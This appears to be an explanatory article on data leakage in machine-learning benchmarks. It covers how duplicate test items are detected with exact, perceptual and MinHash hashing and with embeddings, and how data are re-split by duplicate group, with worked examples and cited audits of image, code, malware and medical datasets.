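# Re-splitting a benchmark after removing contaminated examples, and what the score drop reveals about the original results

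## Test sets, training sets and leakage between them

A machine learning benchmark is a task with fixed data and a fixed scoring rule that researchers use to compare models from different groups. A model learns from one part of the data, the training set, and is then tested on another part, the test set. Researchers use its test score to estimate how well it will do on new cases. Sometimes the training set contains copies of test examples. When researchers find such copies, they usually remove them, split the data again, retrain the published models and compare the new scores with the old. The new scores are often lower, but copied answers are only one of several possible reasons, so the drop does not directly measure the error in the original result.

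*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes a benchmark as a set of inputs, the desired outputs and a method of assessing performance. In the Stanford Sentiment Treebank task, for instance, each input is a film review and the desired output is "positive" or "negative". The score is accuracy, the share of reviews the model labels correctly.

### Training, validation and test data

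Developers fit a model on the training set, using an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs come close to the known answers. They make choices that fitting leaves open, such as how large the model should be or when to stop training, by comparing candidates on a second portion of the data, the validation set. They use the test set only for the final score.

The need for a third portion is easiest to see with programs that have no skill. Suppose twenty programs guess at random on 100 yes-or-no questions. Each will get 50 right on average, but the best of the twenty will typically get about 59 by luck. Picking that program and reporting its 59% would therefore overstate its skill. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the general rule that if researchers choose the model with the smallest test error, that error will underestimate the true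 one, sometimes substantially. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) therefore insist in *Model validation in machine learning* that data used to guide a choice are development data, whatever they are called.

A score on held-out data is an estimate, and Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, spell out of what. Take a model f and a test set of n examples, with inputs x₁ to xₙ and correct answers y₁ to yₙ. The empirical error is the average loss on those examples:

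R̂(f) = (1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Researchers want to know a model's expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is its average loss over fresh cases from the same population. The loss ℓ could be, for example, 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The average loss on a test set is a valid measure of expected error if the test data are independent of the model, are drawn independently from a single distribution, and are numerous enough. Training on test examples breaks the first condition. Even when all three conditions hold, the result applies only to more data of the same kind, on the same task.

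### How a stored answer becomes a score

Contamination, or leakage, occurs when a model's training data includes test examples or copies close enough to give away their answers. Test items with such duplicates in the training data are called leaked, and the rest are called clean. Duplicates range from identical files to merely similar ones.

Suppose a benchmark tests whether a program can sort photographs of mushrooms into edible and poisonous, with equal numbers of each. It has 1,000 labelled training photographs and 100 test photographs, and 30 of the test photographs are copies of training photographs. A program stores every training photograph with its label. Given a new photograph, it returns the label of an identical stored photograph if there is one, and otherwise flips a coin. It gets all 30 leaked photographs right and, on average, 35 of the 70 clean ones, for a score of 65%. The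 program is right only half the time on photographs it hasn't stored, but someone who saw only its score on the leaderboard would conclude that it had learned something about mushrooms.

Real models resemble this program to different degrees. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) used a corpus of 2,047 tabular datasets, planted copies of evaluation rows in the training data, and compared each model's score with its score in a correct evaluation. At 10% duplication, the standardized effect (the average gain divided by the spread of gains across datasets) ranged from 0.37 for naive Bayes to 1.11 for a decision tree. This ordering makes sense because naive Bayes keeps only summary statistics for each class, while an unrestricted tree can grow a branch for a single row. The method closest to the mushroom program, which labels a case by its nearest stored neighbours, had an effect just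 below the tree's.

Public test sets show the same behaviour. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (Swelam, Küken and colleagues, 2026) audited the UCR archive, the standard collection of benchmarks for classifying time series such as sensor readings. In its Crop dataset, 2,753 of the 16,800 test series are identical to a training series. A classifier called MiniRocket got 99.2% of those right and 72.2% of the others. The obvious explanation is that it recalled the repeated series, though they could also be easier to classify. In PowerCons, copies make up 37% of the test set, but MiniRocket scored 99.1% on the rest, so the copies could hardly raise its overall score. In ElectricDevices, it did worse on the repeated series (36.5% against 75.2%) because some copies have contradictory labels.

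### How test items get into training data

Test items can leak into the training set when a benchmark merges two collections that share items. In *R+R*, Yadav and Wilson (2025) examined a benchmark for repairing security flaws in code that combined two overlapping collections, Big-Vul and CVEfixes. When they removed the copies, one model's published accuracy of 44% fell to 13% or 9%, depending on which set, training or test, they removed them from. Collections of medical images can overlap too. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) found that a larger collection of brain-tumour scans contains 82.9% of a popular one, and that papers use the two as if they were separate datasets.

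A single collection can contain copies too, and a random split can put them in both the training and test sets. *BioDefect* (2026) reports that conventional collection methods pick up the same function of a program several times, and that duplicates make up as much as 12.7% of Big-Vul. If a function occurs twice and a fifth of the examples go to the test set at random, the two copies end up in different sets about 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). With five copies, the chance that each set gets at least one is about 67%.

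Leakage is harder to spot when several examples come from one source. A search for identical files finds nothing, but the examples share whatever is peculiar to the source. A widely used malaria dataset contains 27,558 images of cells from about 200 patient slides. According to *MalariaNet*, researchers usually divide it at random by cell, although every filename includes the slide's identifier. The same problem occurs in research on detecting schizophrenia from EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity, because researchers cut each recording into short epochs to get more examples. In *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, Racz and Csukly (2026) screened 95 papers and found that 41 had leakage from the way the data was divided. In their own comparison on a dataset of 28 people, a neural network reached 86.3% when they divided the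 epochs at random and 58.1% when they kept each person's epochs together. On another dataset the gap was only 4 points and statistically uncertain. Whether it is wrong to split one source's examples between the training and test sets depends on the claim. Baygin and colleagues point out that for a claim about new patients, 600 epochs from 30 people are only 30 independent units.

Leakage can also come from preparing the data before splitting them. Augmentation creates altered versions of existing examples, such as mirrored photographs, and oversampling repeats examples of a rare class until the classes are equally large. If either happens before the split, the copies can fall on both sides. Hammad and Rababah (2026), in *Domain-informed density extraction for robust mental health classification*, compared two ways of preparing long Reddit posts about mental health. In the conventional order,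 they cut the posts into chunks, oversampled the chunks and then split them. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, scored 0.960 on macro-F1, an accuracy-like measure that weights all classes equally. When they split the posts first, it scored 0.670. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, fell from 0.686 to 0.658. Hammad and Rababah moved chunking and oversampling together, so the figures do not separate the effects of the two steps.

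Test questions get into language models' training data through the web. Benchmark creators post their test sets publicly, and people quote the questions elsewhere online. Developers then train their models on huge, lightly curated web crawls. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, researchers neither know nor control what was in the training data when they evaluate a model.

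Estimates of how common leakage is depend on how it is defined. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields that reported errors in 294 papers, a figure they called a lower bound. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. Both totals cover more than contamination. They count any spurious link between inputs and answers that comes from collecting, sampling or processing the data, and they include studies with no separate test set. Of the 41 reviews on the list, four report duplicates across the training and test sets, and eleven report some other dependence between training and test samples.

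The recent audit of the UCR archive comes closer to counting contamination itself. Swelam and colleagues found that the test set is not independent of the training set in 41 of the archive's 128 datasets. In 17 of these, at least one test series is an exact copy of a training series. In the other 24, the two sets share sources, such as people, in a way that undermines the test. For another 65 datasets, the records are too incomplete to check whether the two sets are independent.

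### Data that researchers can divide again, and data that they cannot

Many benchmarks include their own training set. Outside researchers can search the training and test sets for copies, re-split the data and retrain the published models, as long as the code is available and the training is affordable.

This is rarely possible with pretrained language models. The developer has already trained the model on a corpus far larger than any benchmark, and outsiders can seldom inspect that corpus, let alone repeat the training. Publishing the weights, the numbers a model has learned, does not help much because they contain no list of the training documents. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) examined models that answer questions about tissue samples. For some models, every case in one test set overlapped with the training data. For others, the audit detected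 no overlap but could not rule it out, because their developers had either not disclosed the pretraining data or had used web images without identifiers to match.

Both situations can apply to one model. The code-repair model whose score fell from 44% was CodeT5, pretrained on a large body of code and then fine-tuned on the benchmark's own examples. Re-splitting the benchmark removes leakage from the fine-tuning but not from the pretraining.

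### Published, reproduced and clean scores

When a method can be retrained, researchers can compare three scores. The published score is the original paper's result on the original split, the paper's division of the data into training and test sets. The reproduced score is what other researchers get when they retrain the method on that split. The clean score is what the method gets when retrained on a clean split, in which no test example has a duplicate in the training set.

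The drop is the reproduced score minus the clean score. Using the published score instead would mix in differences in software, settings and random starting points that are unrelated to leakage. The inflation is the part of a score due to training on the test items. Measuring it exactly would require the score the same model would have got on the same items if they had been missing from its training data.

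The mushroom benchmark shows how the two can differ. The table adds two more programs and shows the drop in score under the simplest method, which is deleting the 30 leaked photographs from the test.

| Program | Leaked items right (of 30) | Clean items right (of 70) | Original score | Clean score | Drop | Inflation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stores photographs, otherwise guesses | 30 | 35 | 65% | 50% | 15 points | 15 points |
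| Recognises 80% of any photographs, and also stores them | 30 | 56 | 86% | 80% | 6 points | 6 points |
| Recognises mushrooms, stores nothing | 27 | 49 | 76% | 70% | 6 points | 0 points |

For the last program, the leaked photographs show common, easily recognised species. It would get 27 of them right whether or not copies were in its training data, so its score falls only because the remaining test is harder. Its score falls by the same amount as that of the program above it, and nobody could tell the two apart from the original and clean scores alone. Removing copies from the training data instead of the test data adds another possible cause of a change in score, because the model then has fewer examples to learn from.

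The drop can also understate the effect of leakage. In the larger of the brain-tumour collections, Vangala and colleagues found a near-identical training image for 460 of the 1,600 test images, or 28.8%. They trained nine types of network and scored them with and without those test images. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, changed by less than one percentage point on average. Among the test images whose patient they could trace, however, 95.5% came from a patient who also had images in the training set, and deleting the near-identical images leaves most of that overlap in place.

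## What counts as a duplicate, and how duplicates are found

A search finds only the duplicates its definition covers, and researchers use several definitions. Exact duplicates are identical in the form the model receives. Near-duplicates are examples whose similarity exceeds a stated threshold under a stated measure. Semantic duplicates have the same content, and therefore the same answer, in a different form. Same-source duplicates are different pieces of one original, such as a slide, a recording or a patient's brain scan. Two slices of one scan are different pictures, so a search for near-identical images can miss them.

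### Four hard cases

Saving a photograph again in a format that keeps every pixel changes the file but not the picture, so for a model that works on pixels the two copies are exact duplicates. Saving it as a JPEG slightly alters many pixel values, so the copies are only near-duplicates, even if nobody can tell them apart by eye. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of one photograph stored as two files with the same dimensions and different pixels. Matching by file name is even less reliable. *Only Means Only* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for blending pasted objects into photographs, first matched images by name. A later check of the pixels found three test photographs that were recompressed training photographs under other names.

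Researchers who study copied code sort clones into four types. Type-1 clones differ only in spacing and comments. Type-2 clones have renamed variables, which changes the text but not what the program does. Type-3 clones have some altered statements, and type-4 clones do the same job with different code. *VulCoCo* (2025) reports a function with a known security flaw that turned up in another project with different formatting, naming and style.

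A program can find renamed copies by replacing every variable name with a placeholder before comparing. If it uses the same placeholder X everywhere, a function that returns a − b and one that returns b − a both become X − X and match, although they compute different things. Numbered placeholders avoid this false match. *Unveiling Code Clone Patterns in Open Source VR Software* (2025) tried both and counted more clones with the single placeholder, as expected, since any code that matches with numbered placeholders also matches with a single one. A renamed copy is a near-duplicate for a model that reads variable names, but an exact duplicate for a model that receives code with the names already replaced.

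The questions "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Which city is Australia's seat of government?" are semantic duplicates because they have the same answer but few words in common. A search by wording will tend to miss this pair and instead match the first question with "What is the capital of Austria?", which has almost the same words but a different answer.

Two cells cropped from the same microscope slide can leak information between training and test sets even if they don't look alike. *When Cell Crops Share a Parent* (Ghosh, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) examines SIPaKMeD, a benchmark of 4,049 cervical cells cropped from 966 microscope fields. When Ghosh and colleagues split the cells at random, with a fifth going to the test set, 92.6% of test cells had a sibling from the same field in the training set, but only 52.6% shared any pixels with a training image. They also trained a network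 to tell 424 fields apart. It identified the right field for 25.7% of new cells, and for 18.7% when given only the background, compared with 0.24% by chance. Every field in SIPaKMeD contains cells of a single class, so a model that recognises the field can use it to predict the cell's class.

The best way to find same-source duplicates is to look up where each example came from. SIPaKMeD's file names identify the parent image, although *Reliability-Aware Hybrid-K Ensemble Selection for Cervical Cytology Classification* (2026) acknowledges that its split ignored them and assigned cells by class alone. Where the identifiers are missing, researchers can sometimes recover them. Vangala and colleagues matched the brain-tumour images to an earlier release that included patient codes, and found that its 3,064 slices came from 233 patients. That release stores its images with rows and columns swapped,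 so anyone who doesn't swap them back will find no matches and could conclude that there is no overlap.

Whether two similar examples count as duplicates also depends on the task. RVL-CDIP is a benchmark of 400,000 scanned pages that models sort into types such as invoice, letter or form. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, count two copies of one order form as near-duplicates even if different customers filled them in, because the layout largely determines the type. In a benchmark that asked for the total on each form, the same two pages would have different answers. In the captioning data that Zhang and colleagues audited, each example consists of an image, a caption and a human rating of that caption, so a repeated image with a new caption is not a duplicate. Almost half the examples in one of their test sets show an image that also occurs in a training set, but only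 one of the 11,982 has the same caption too.

### Hashing the model's input

The search that takes the least computation uses a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a piece of data. Identical data always give the same string, and different data practically never do. The program stores the hash of every training example in a table and looks up each test example's hash there, which avoids comparing every pair. But changing a single byte produces an unrelated hash, so researchers first normalize the examples by removing differences they want to ignore. For text, this can mean converting to lower case and deleting punctuation. Zhang and colleagues decoded each image file into red, green and blue pixel values and hashed those values along with the width and height.

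Whether hashing finds a duplicate depends on what is hashed. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (Larson and Leach, October 2026) audits ten benchmarks that turn each program into an image, usually by treating its bytes as shades of grey. Models then classify the image, in most cases by the malware's type or family. Benchmark creators who remove duplicates usually hash the program file, but Larson and Leach point out that two Android apps can differ only in a signing certificate and a version number. Their files have different hashes, but their code is the same and produces the same image.

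No file hash occurs twice in MalNet-Tiny, one of the ten benchmarks, but 14.9% of its test images are pixel-for-pixel identical to a training image. MaleX, a collection of over a million Windows programs, has no repeated file hashes either, but 13.3% of its images have an identical copy. More than 17,000 of these images belong to groups of identical images that include both malware and harmless programs, which no model could tell apart from the image alone.

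Converting data to another form can create duplicates. Virus-MNIST makes each image from only the first kilobyte of a program, and 35.7% of its images have an exact copy, the highest rate in the audit. Larson and Leach also compared two representations of the programs in MOTIF, a collection whose creators had already removed duplicates. They found that 2.2% of the lists of measured features were near-duplicates, compared with 19.7% of the images. A benchmark's duplicate count therefore means little unless we know which form of the data the model will receive.

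### Perceptual hashes

A perceptual hash is a string of bits that changes little when the image changes little. Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Collections*, used one to search 564,885 three-dimensional medical scans from 1,034 public datasets. Their program shrinks each scan to a grid of 16 × 16 × 16 points and finds the median brightness. It then writes a 1 for each point above the median and a 0 for the rest, which gives 4,096 bits. The program flags pairs of scans whose hashes differ in 100 or fewer positions, a count known as the Hamming distance. Brightening a scan hardly affects its hash, because most points stay on the same side of the median. Rotating, flipping or cropping it can change the hash completely.

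Kirchhoff and colleagues tested the search by inspecting 5,000 pairs by hand. Of 1,000 flagged pairs, 989 were real duplicates. Of 4,000 unflagged pairs, which were above the threshold, 974 were duplicates that the search had missed, many of them different reconstructions of one scan. Each unflagged pair joined a scan to the closest match the program could find for it, so these figures do not give the share of all duplicates that the search missed. That share seems large, because adjusted searches for particular datasets and manual tracing brought the total to 118,487 duplicate pairs, of which the standard hash had found only 56,051.

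On other images, hashing can produce false matches. A common 64-bit hash records whether brightness rises or falls between neighbouring points of a shrunken image. Vangala and colleagues tried it with a threshold of 5 bits on a set of chest X-rays in which comparing files and comparing pixels had found no duplicates, and it flagged 93% of the test images. Chest X-rays all show the same anatomy in nearly the same pose, so their coarse patterns of light and dark are similar. Vangala and colleagues switched to the correlation between images at 64 × 64 pixels, which keeps more detail.

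A perceptual hash can also serve as a first filter. *AgroGround* (2026), which tests models on agricultural photographs, used a 64-bit hash of each image's 8 × 8 lowest frequencies, which capture its broadest patterns of light and dark. Pairs whose hashes differed by at most 6 bits went on to a second similarity check. The paper treated pairs scoring 0.90 or below as accidental matches and kept the test image. It treated scores between 0.90 and 0.97 as ambiguous and removed the test image.

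### Jaccard similarity and MinHash

For text and code, a common measure is Jaccard similarity. A program represents each document as a set, either of its words or of short overlapping runs of words or characters, called shingles. The similarity of sets A and B is the number of elements they share divided by the number that occur in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The two questions about Australia share three of their ten distinct words ("is", "of" and, without its possessive ending, "Australia"), so their similarity is 0.3. The Australia and Austria questions that begin "What is the capital" share five of their seven distinct words, so their similarity is 0.71.

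Computing this for every pair takes too long in a large collection. A million documents form half a trillion pairs, and the textbook chapter *Finding Similar Items* estimates that a laptop would need almost six days to compare them at a microsecond each. MinHash reduces the work by replacing each set with a short signature. It puts all the words in the collection in a random order, and a document's minhash is the first word in that order that the document contains.

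The chance that two documents have the same minhash equals their Jaccard similarity. Each word that appears in at least one of the documents is equally likely to come first in a random order. If the first word is in both documents, it is the minhash of both, and if it is in only one, the minhashes differ. So the chance of agreement is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in either document. Repeating this with 100 random orders gives each document a signature of 100 entries, and the share of entries on which two signatures agree estimates the documents' Jaccard similarity. In practice, programs use random hash functions to imitate the random orders.

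The signatures are shorter than the documents, but there are still half a trillion pairs of them. The next step, locality-sensitive hashing, avoids comparing most of these. The program divides each signature into b bands of r entries and, for each band, puts documents with identical entries in the same bucket. Two documents become a candidate pair if they share a bucket for at least one band. If their similarity is s, they agree on all r entries of a given band with probability s^r. They fail to do so in every one of the b bands with probability (1 − s^r)^b. The probability that they become a candidate pair is therefore

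1 − (1 − s^r)^b

With 100 entries in 20 bands of five (r = 5, b = 20), this gives:

| Similarity s | Chance of agreeing in a given band, s⁵ | Chance of becoming a candidate pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.47 |
| 0.6 | 0.078 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.328 | 0.9996 |

The probability of becoming a candidate climbs steeply around a similarity of roughly (1/b)^(1/r), which is 0.55 here. More bands with fewer entries each would move this climb to a lower similarity but produce more candidates to check. Leskovec (2025) notes in his Stanford lecture slides that a well-designed search examines only a small fraction of the data but can miss similar items. With the settings here, the search misses about one pair in 3,000 at a similarity of 0.8. The paraphrased Australia question, at 0.3, has only a 5% chance of becoming a candidate, while the Austria question has a 98% chance.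 Checking the candidates' actual Jaccard similarity wouldn't help, because that measure ranks the two questions in the wrong order.

In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2022), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found one 61-word sentence repeated more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used web corpus. They also found that overlap with the training data affected over 4% of the validation sets of standard datasets. After this paper, searching for repeated text became a standard part of preparing language-model data.

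### Nearest neighbours in an embedding space

An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained network computes from an input. Similar inputs tend to get similar lists, so a program can look for duplicates among each test example's nearest neighbours in the training set. This can find paraphrases that share few words, but it can also match questions on the same subject that have different answers, so researchers often check the matches by another method.

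Larson and Leach looked for duplicates among RVL-CDIP's scanned pages. Perceptual hashes were unsuitable because two scans of one page can differ considerably in noise and distortion, and because forms from one template have different entries. Instead, they computed an embedding of every page with CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, and kept the ten most similar training pages for each test page. They then used a second program to match visual details in the two pages, such as corners of printed boxes, and to compare their text. They counted a pair as a duplicate if it had at least 100 matching details and a text similarity of at least 0.2.

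Larson and Leach set these thresholds using 1,472 hand-judged candidate pairs, 403 of them true matches. The method found 82.9% of the true matches and made no false ones. It found a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set for 35.2% of the test pages. They call this a lower bound because the second stage misses about one true match in six. The first stage may miss others, which the hand-judged pairs can't show because they all came from its candidates.

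Even a careful search can miss duplicates. Researchers created ciFAIR-10 by comparing features from a trained network to find duplicates in CIFAR-10, a classic benchmark of small photographs, and then removing them. *Watertight Data Splits*, a 2025 poster from Los Alamos National Laboratory, reports more than 190 further duplicates in the cleaned version, adding 68% to the 286 originally found. According to the poster, none of the several image similarity measures it lists identifies duplicates with full accuracy.

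### What detection errors do to the clean score

Missed copies inflate the clean score. In the mushroom benchmark, the program that stores photographs and guesses on the rest fell from 65% to 50% when all 30 leaked photographs were removed. If the search finds only 20 of them, 80 photographs are left. The program gets the 10 remaining copies right and, on average, 35 of the other 70, for a score of 56%. The score then drops by 9 points, although leakage had raised the original score by 15.

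False matches remove legitimate data, and probably not at random. An image that resembles many others is probably typical, and typical images tend to be easy. The program that recognises mushrooms and stores nothing gets 49 of the 70 clean photographs right, or 70%. If the search wrongly removes 20 typical ones, of which the program gets 18 right, its score on the other 50 falls to 62%, an 8-point drop that isn't caused by leakage. If researchers delete false matches from the training set instead, the model has fewer distinct examples to learn from.

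Errors can spread when researchers link duplicates into groups. If example A matches B and B matches C, all three belong to one group, even if A and C are not very similar. A single false match can therefore merge two large, unrelated groups.

### Choosing a threshold

In the malware audit, Larson and Leach treated two images as near-duplicates if their 64-bit perceptual hashes differed in at most 4 bits. They tested this threshold by measuring how often matched images had different labels, since a conflict means either the match is false or one of the labels is questionable. On five of the seven benchmarks they checked, at most 0.15% of matched pairs had different labels, compared with 50% to 99% of random pairs. On Malimg the rate was 18.7%, but it was 20.1% even for pairs with identical hashes, and all the conflicting pairs came from one group of 906 images with two family names. On MalNet-Tiny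 the rate rose from 7.7% for identical hashes to 10.5% at 4 bits, so a few of the looser matches there may be false.

The same check can show that a measure is unsuitable. MaleX also provides its programs as images based on how often pairs of bytes occur together. Among these byte-pair images, 41.8% of the image pairs with identical perceptual hashes had different family labels, compared with 2.3% for the ordinary images. Larson and Leach did not use the hash on the byte-pair images.

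However, labels can't reveal a false match between two programs of the same family. As an independent check, Larson and Leach used MOTIF, which includes the programs themselves, and compared the files using TLSH, a hash that gives similar files a low distance. The median distance was 1 for pairs with identical image hashes, 4 for pairs whose hashes differed by 1 to 4 bits, and 280 for other pairs from the same family. The matched images therefore came from nearly identical programs, and the low distances are much stronger evidence of a true match than a shared label is.

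They also tested how much the results depended on the threshold. On MaleVis, the share of leaked test images was 38.3% at a threshold of 0 and 50.6% at 4. When they rebuilt the split and retrained a network at each of four thresholds, accuracy fell by 3.67 points at 0, the strictest, and by 5.87, 6.12 and 7.34 points at 2, 4 and 8. These figures don't show which threshold is right, since a looser rule can increase the drop by catching more real copies or by removing more legitimate images. The 6.12-point drop is also uncertain by about 2.5 points either way, so the differences between neighbouring thresholds may be partly noise.

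Changing the threshold sometimes has little effect on the number of duplicates found, because few pairs lie near it. Vangala and colleagues found 460 leaked brain images at a correlation threshold of 0.98 and 432 at 0.995. But in *Only Means Only*, the number of suspected pairs rose from 4 at a Hamming distance of 0 to 19 at a distance of 6 and 78 at a distance of 8. Nobody had checked the additional pairs, so they could be real copies, false matches or a mix of the two.

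In the captioning audit, exact matching found nearly all the duplicates. Zhang and colleagues studied collections of human ratings that researchers use to train and test programs for scoring image captions. They first counted a test example as duplicated only if a training set contained the same pixels with the same caption. They then loosened both conditions, so that images matched if their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.97 (1 means they point in the same direction), and captions matched if they were the same apart from capitals and punctuation or had a character similarity above 0.9. Three of the four large overlaps between collections rose, from 68.4% to 68.6%, from 50.2% to 51.1%, and from 24.4% to 24.5%, while the fourth stayed at 43.3%.

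The likely reason is that these collections had reused one another's images and ratings directly, whereas malware authors release many slightly different versions of a program. Small overlaps were more sensitive to the rule. The share of one test set that also appeared in its own collection's training set rose from 2.2% to 3.8%, and another overlap rose from 0.1% to 1.3%.

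## Removing duplicates and dividing the data again

A search for duplicates produces a list of matching pairs. Researchers can turn this list into a clean split in seven steps:

1. Link the two examples in every matching pair.
2. Put examples in the same duplicate group if a link or a chain of links connects them. An example without links forms a group of its own.
3. Settle conflicts in groups whose members have different labels.
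4. Keep either one representative of each group or the whole group.
5. Assign each group as a unit to the training, validation or test set.
6. Search for any overlap that remains between the sets.
7. Freeze the split and publish it with a list of the removed items.

For instance, if the matching pairs among six examples A to F are A–B, B–C and D–E, the groups are {A, B, C}, {D, E} and {F}. These groups are the connected components of a graph. *Refnd* (Lavertu, Côté and colleagues, 2026) describes the method formally for biochemical data. The method links two examples if the distance between them is below a threshold τ, then assigns each component to either the training set or the test set. Provided the search found every link, no training example can be closer than τ to a test example, because the two would have been linked and placed in the same group.

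### Why a new random division recreates the leak

Shuffling the data and dividing them again without groups brings most of the leakage back. Suppose a fraction q of the examples goes to the test set, and take a test item from a group of k copies. Each of the other k − 1 copies also lands in the test set with probability q, so all of them do with a probability of about q^(k−1). The chance that at least one is in the training set is therefore about

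1 − q^(k−1)

In a random 80/20 split, the probability that a test example with k copies in the dataset has at least one other copy in the training set is 0.80 for k = 2, 0.96 for k = 3 and 0.992 for k = 4. The probability for k = 2 is 0.80 even though only 32% of pairs are split between the two sets, because most of the other pairs are entirely in the training set and contribute no test examples.

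Ghosh and colleagues apply the same formula to cells cropped from one microscope image. In CRIC, a benchmark with 11,534 cells from 400 slides, a random division leaves 99.97% of test cells with another cell from the same image in the training set.

Benchmarks with many copies behave as the formula predicts. In RVL-CDIP, 35.2% of test pages have a counterpart in the training set, and Larson and Leach found almost the same rate, 35.4%, for validation pages. Such close agreement would be unlikely if the leakage came from one unlucky draw, so another random draw would leak about as much. Leis and Ma (2026), in *Scoring, Not Learning*, studied cheese photographs collected through web searches, which often return the same picture under several file names. When they shuffled the file names and split them 70/15/15, 60.5% of test images had a pixel-identical copy in the training set.

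### Conflicting labels

When identical inputs have different labels, a model that always gives the same answer to the same input must get some of them wrong. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examines a benchmark of decisions based on written policies, whose test set has 60 groups of identical inputs with conflicting labels. Across these groups, 61 items have the less frequent label, so such a model must miss at least 61 of the 11,545 test items. The audit does not count these 61 as labelling errors because it cannot determine which label in each group is right.

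When duplicates have conflicting labels, researchers can remove the whole group or pick a label by rule. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting malicious add-ons for AI agents, leaves out every conflicting group because a majority vote would add a judgement that its sources never made. *BioDivergence* (2026), which collects pairs of contradictory biomedical claims, had 635 duplicate identifiers, 591 with conflicting labels. It gave priority to labels from a language model over labels from simple rules. This keeps more data, but the clean score then depends partly on whether the language model was right.

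Examples with identical inputs sometimes have different labels because the measured results really differed. Han and Zhou (2026), in *Provenance-grouped protocol for evaluating machine learning in perovskite photovoltaics*, analysed records of 23,620 solar cells, 62.3% of which have exactly the same recorded recipe as another cell. The largest group contains 60 separately made cells with efficiencies from 13.48% to 16.53%. Deleting 59 of them would discard genuine measurements, so Han and Zhou kept each such group together on one side of the split.

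### One representative or the whole group

If the test set contains a group of 40 copies, one success or failure counts 40 times. Keeping only one example from each group avoids this but can discard a lot of data. In their malware audit, Larson and Leach reduced every group to one image and lost 31.6% of Malimg and 58% of MaleVis.

Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) built *E-Waste-Bench* from photographs of data-centre hardware. They kept near-duplicates for training because each reseller's copy has its own watermark and framing. They drew the test images from a pool with only one image from each group of near-duplicates, and kept near-duplicates of the test images out of training.

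### Assigning groups and checking the split

A simple way to assign the groups is to start with the largest and put each one into the set furthest below its intended size. Doing this separately for each class or subject keeps the sets similar. *BioDivergence* aims for a 70/15/15 split within each biomedical domain, counting examples rather than groups.

The final check has to look for duplicates that the grouping step could have missed, or the split will pass automatically. Leis and Ma grouped images whose perceptual hashes differed by at most 2 bits, then inspected candidate pairs that differed by up to 4 bits. They found 49 near-identical pairs still split between the training and test sets, affecting at most 0.9% of test images.

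Checking for duplicates by the wrong identifier can miss most of the leakage. In *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?*, Grynets, Babenko and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent that translates database code, using 1,833 source snippets paired with reference answers. Automated tests confirmed that no source snippet or pair appeared in both the training and held-out data. But the 1,833 snippets had only 664 different answers, and 72% of the held-out snippets had an answer that also appeared in the training data.

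Freezing the split stops researchers from choosing one that gives the result they want. Ghosh and colleagues hashed their splits and recorded the hashes before training the first model of their main study. They recommend that benchmark creators publish hashed lists of their splits so that others can confirm they are using the same ones. *Ampe-DB* (2026), which presents a dataset for recognising human activity in a Ghanaian game, checked every split for overlap and then froze the benchmark. It later found that one of its model-selection steps was unstable, but used this only to interpret the results. Publishing a list of removed items also lets other researchers check it for false matches.

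### Which data to change

Dividing all the data again is the most drastic repair. Researchers can also delete the leaked items' copies from the training set, delete the leaked items from the test set, or replace those items with new ones. The table shows how each repair would change the mushroom benchmark, which has 1,000 training and 100 test photographs, assuming that each of the 30 leaked photographs has one copy in the training set.

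| Repair | Training photographs | Test photographs | What it preserves | Can researchers score models they have already trained? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete copies from training | 970 | 100 | The test set | No, they must retrain |
| Delete leaked items from the test | 1,000 | 70 | The training set | Yes |
| Replace leaked test items | 1,000 | 100 | The training set and the size of the test | Yes |
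| Remove copies and divide anew | about 973 | about 97 | Neither set | No, they must retrain |

Deleting duplicates from the training set keeps the test questions the same, so a harder or easier test cannot explain the drop in score. However, the model has less data to learn from. Deleting them from the test set avoids retraining but changes which questions are scored. The choice can affect the clean score, as it did when Yadav and Wilson cleaned a code-repair benchmark both ways.

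Scoring an old model on the new test set is an easy mistake to make after dividing the data again. Some of the test items may come from the old training set, so the model may have already seen them. *All that structure matches does not glitter* (2025) describes this problem for carbon-24, a dataset of carbon crystal structures. The paper removed duplicates and divided the rest at random without keeping the new test set separate from the original training set, so it did not directly compare models trained on the old and new data.

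The best-known case of replacement is ciFAIR, a repaired version of the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, trained a small network on the original training images and used its features to find the nearest training image for every test image. One person inspected the pairs, starting with the closest, and stopped after judging 20 in a row to be different. This search found 286 leaked test images in CIFAR-10 and 891 in CIFAR-100, as well as 39 and 104 duplicates, respectively, within the test sets.

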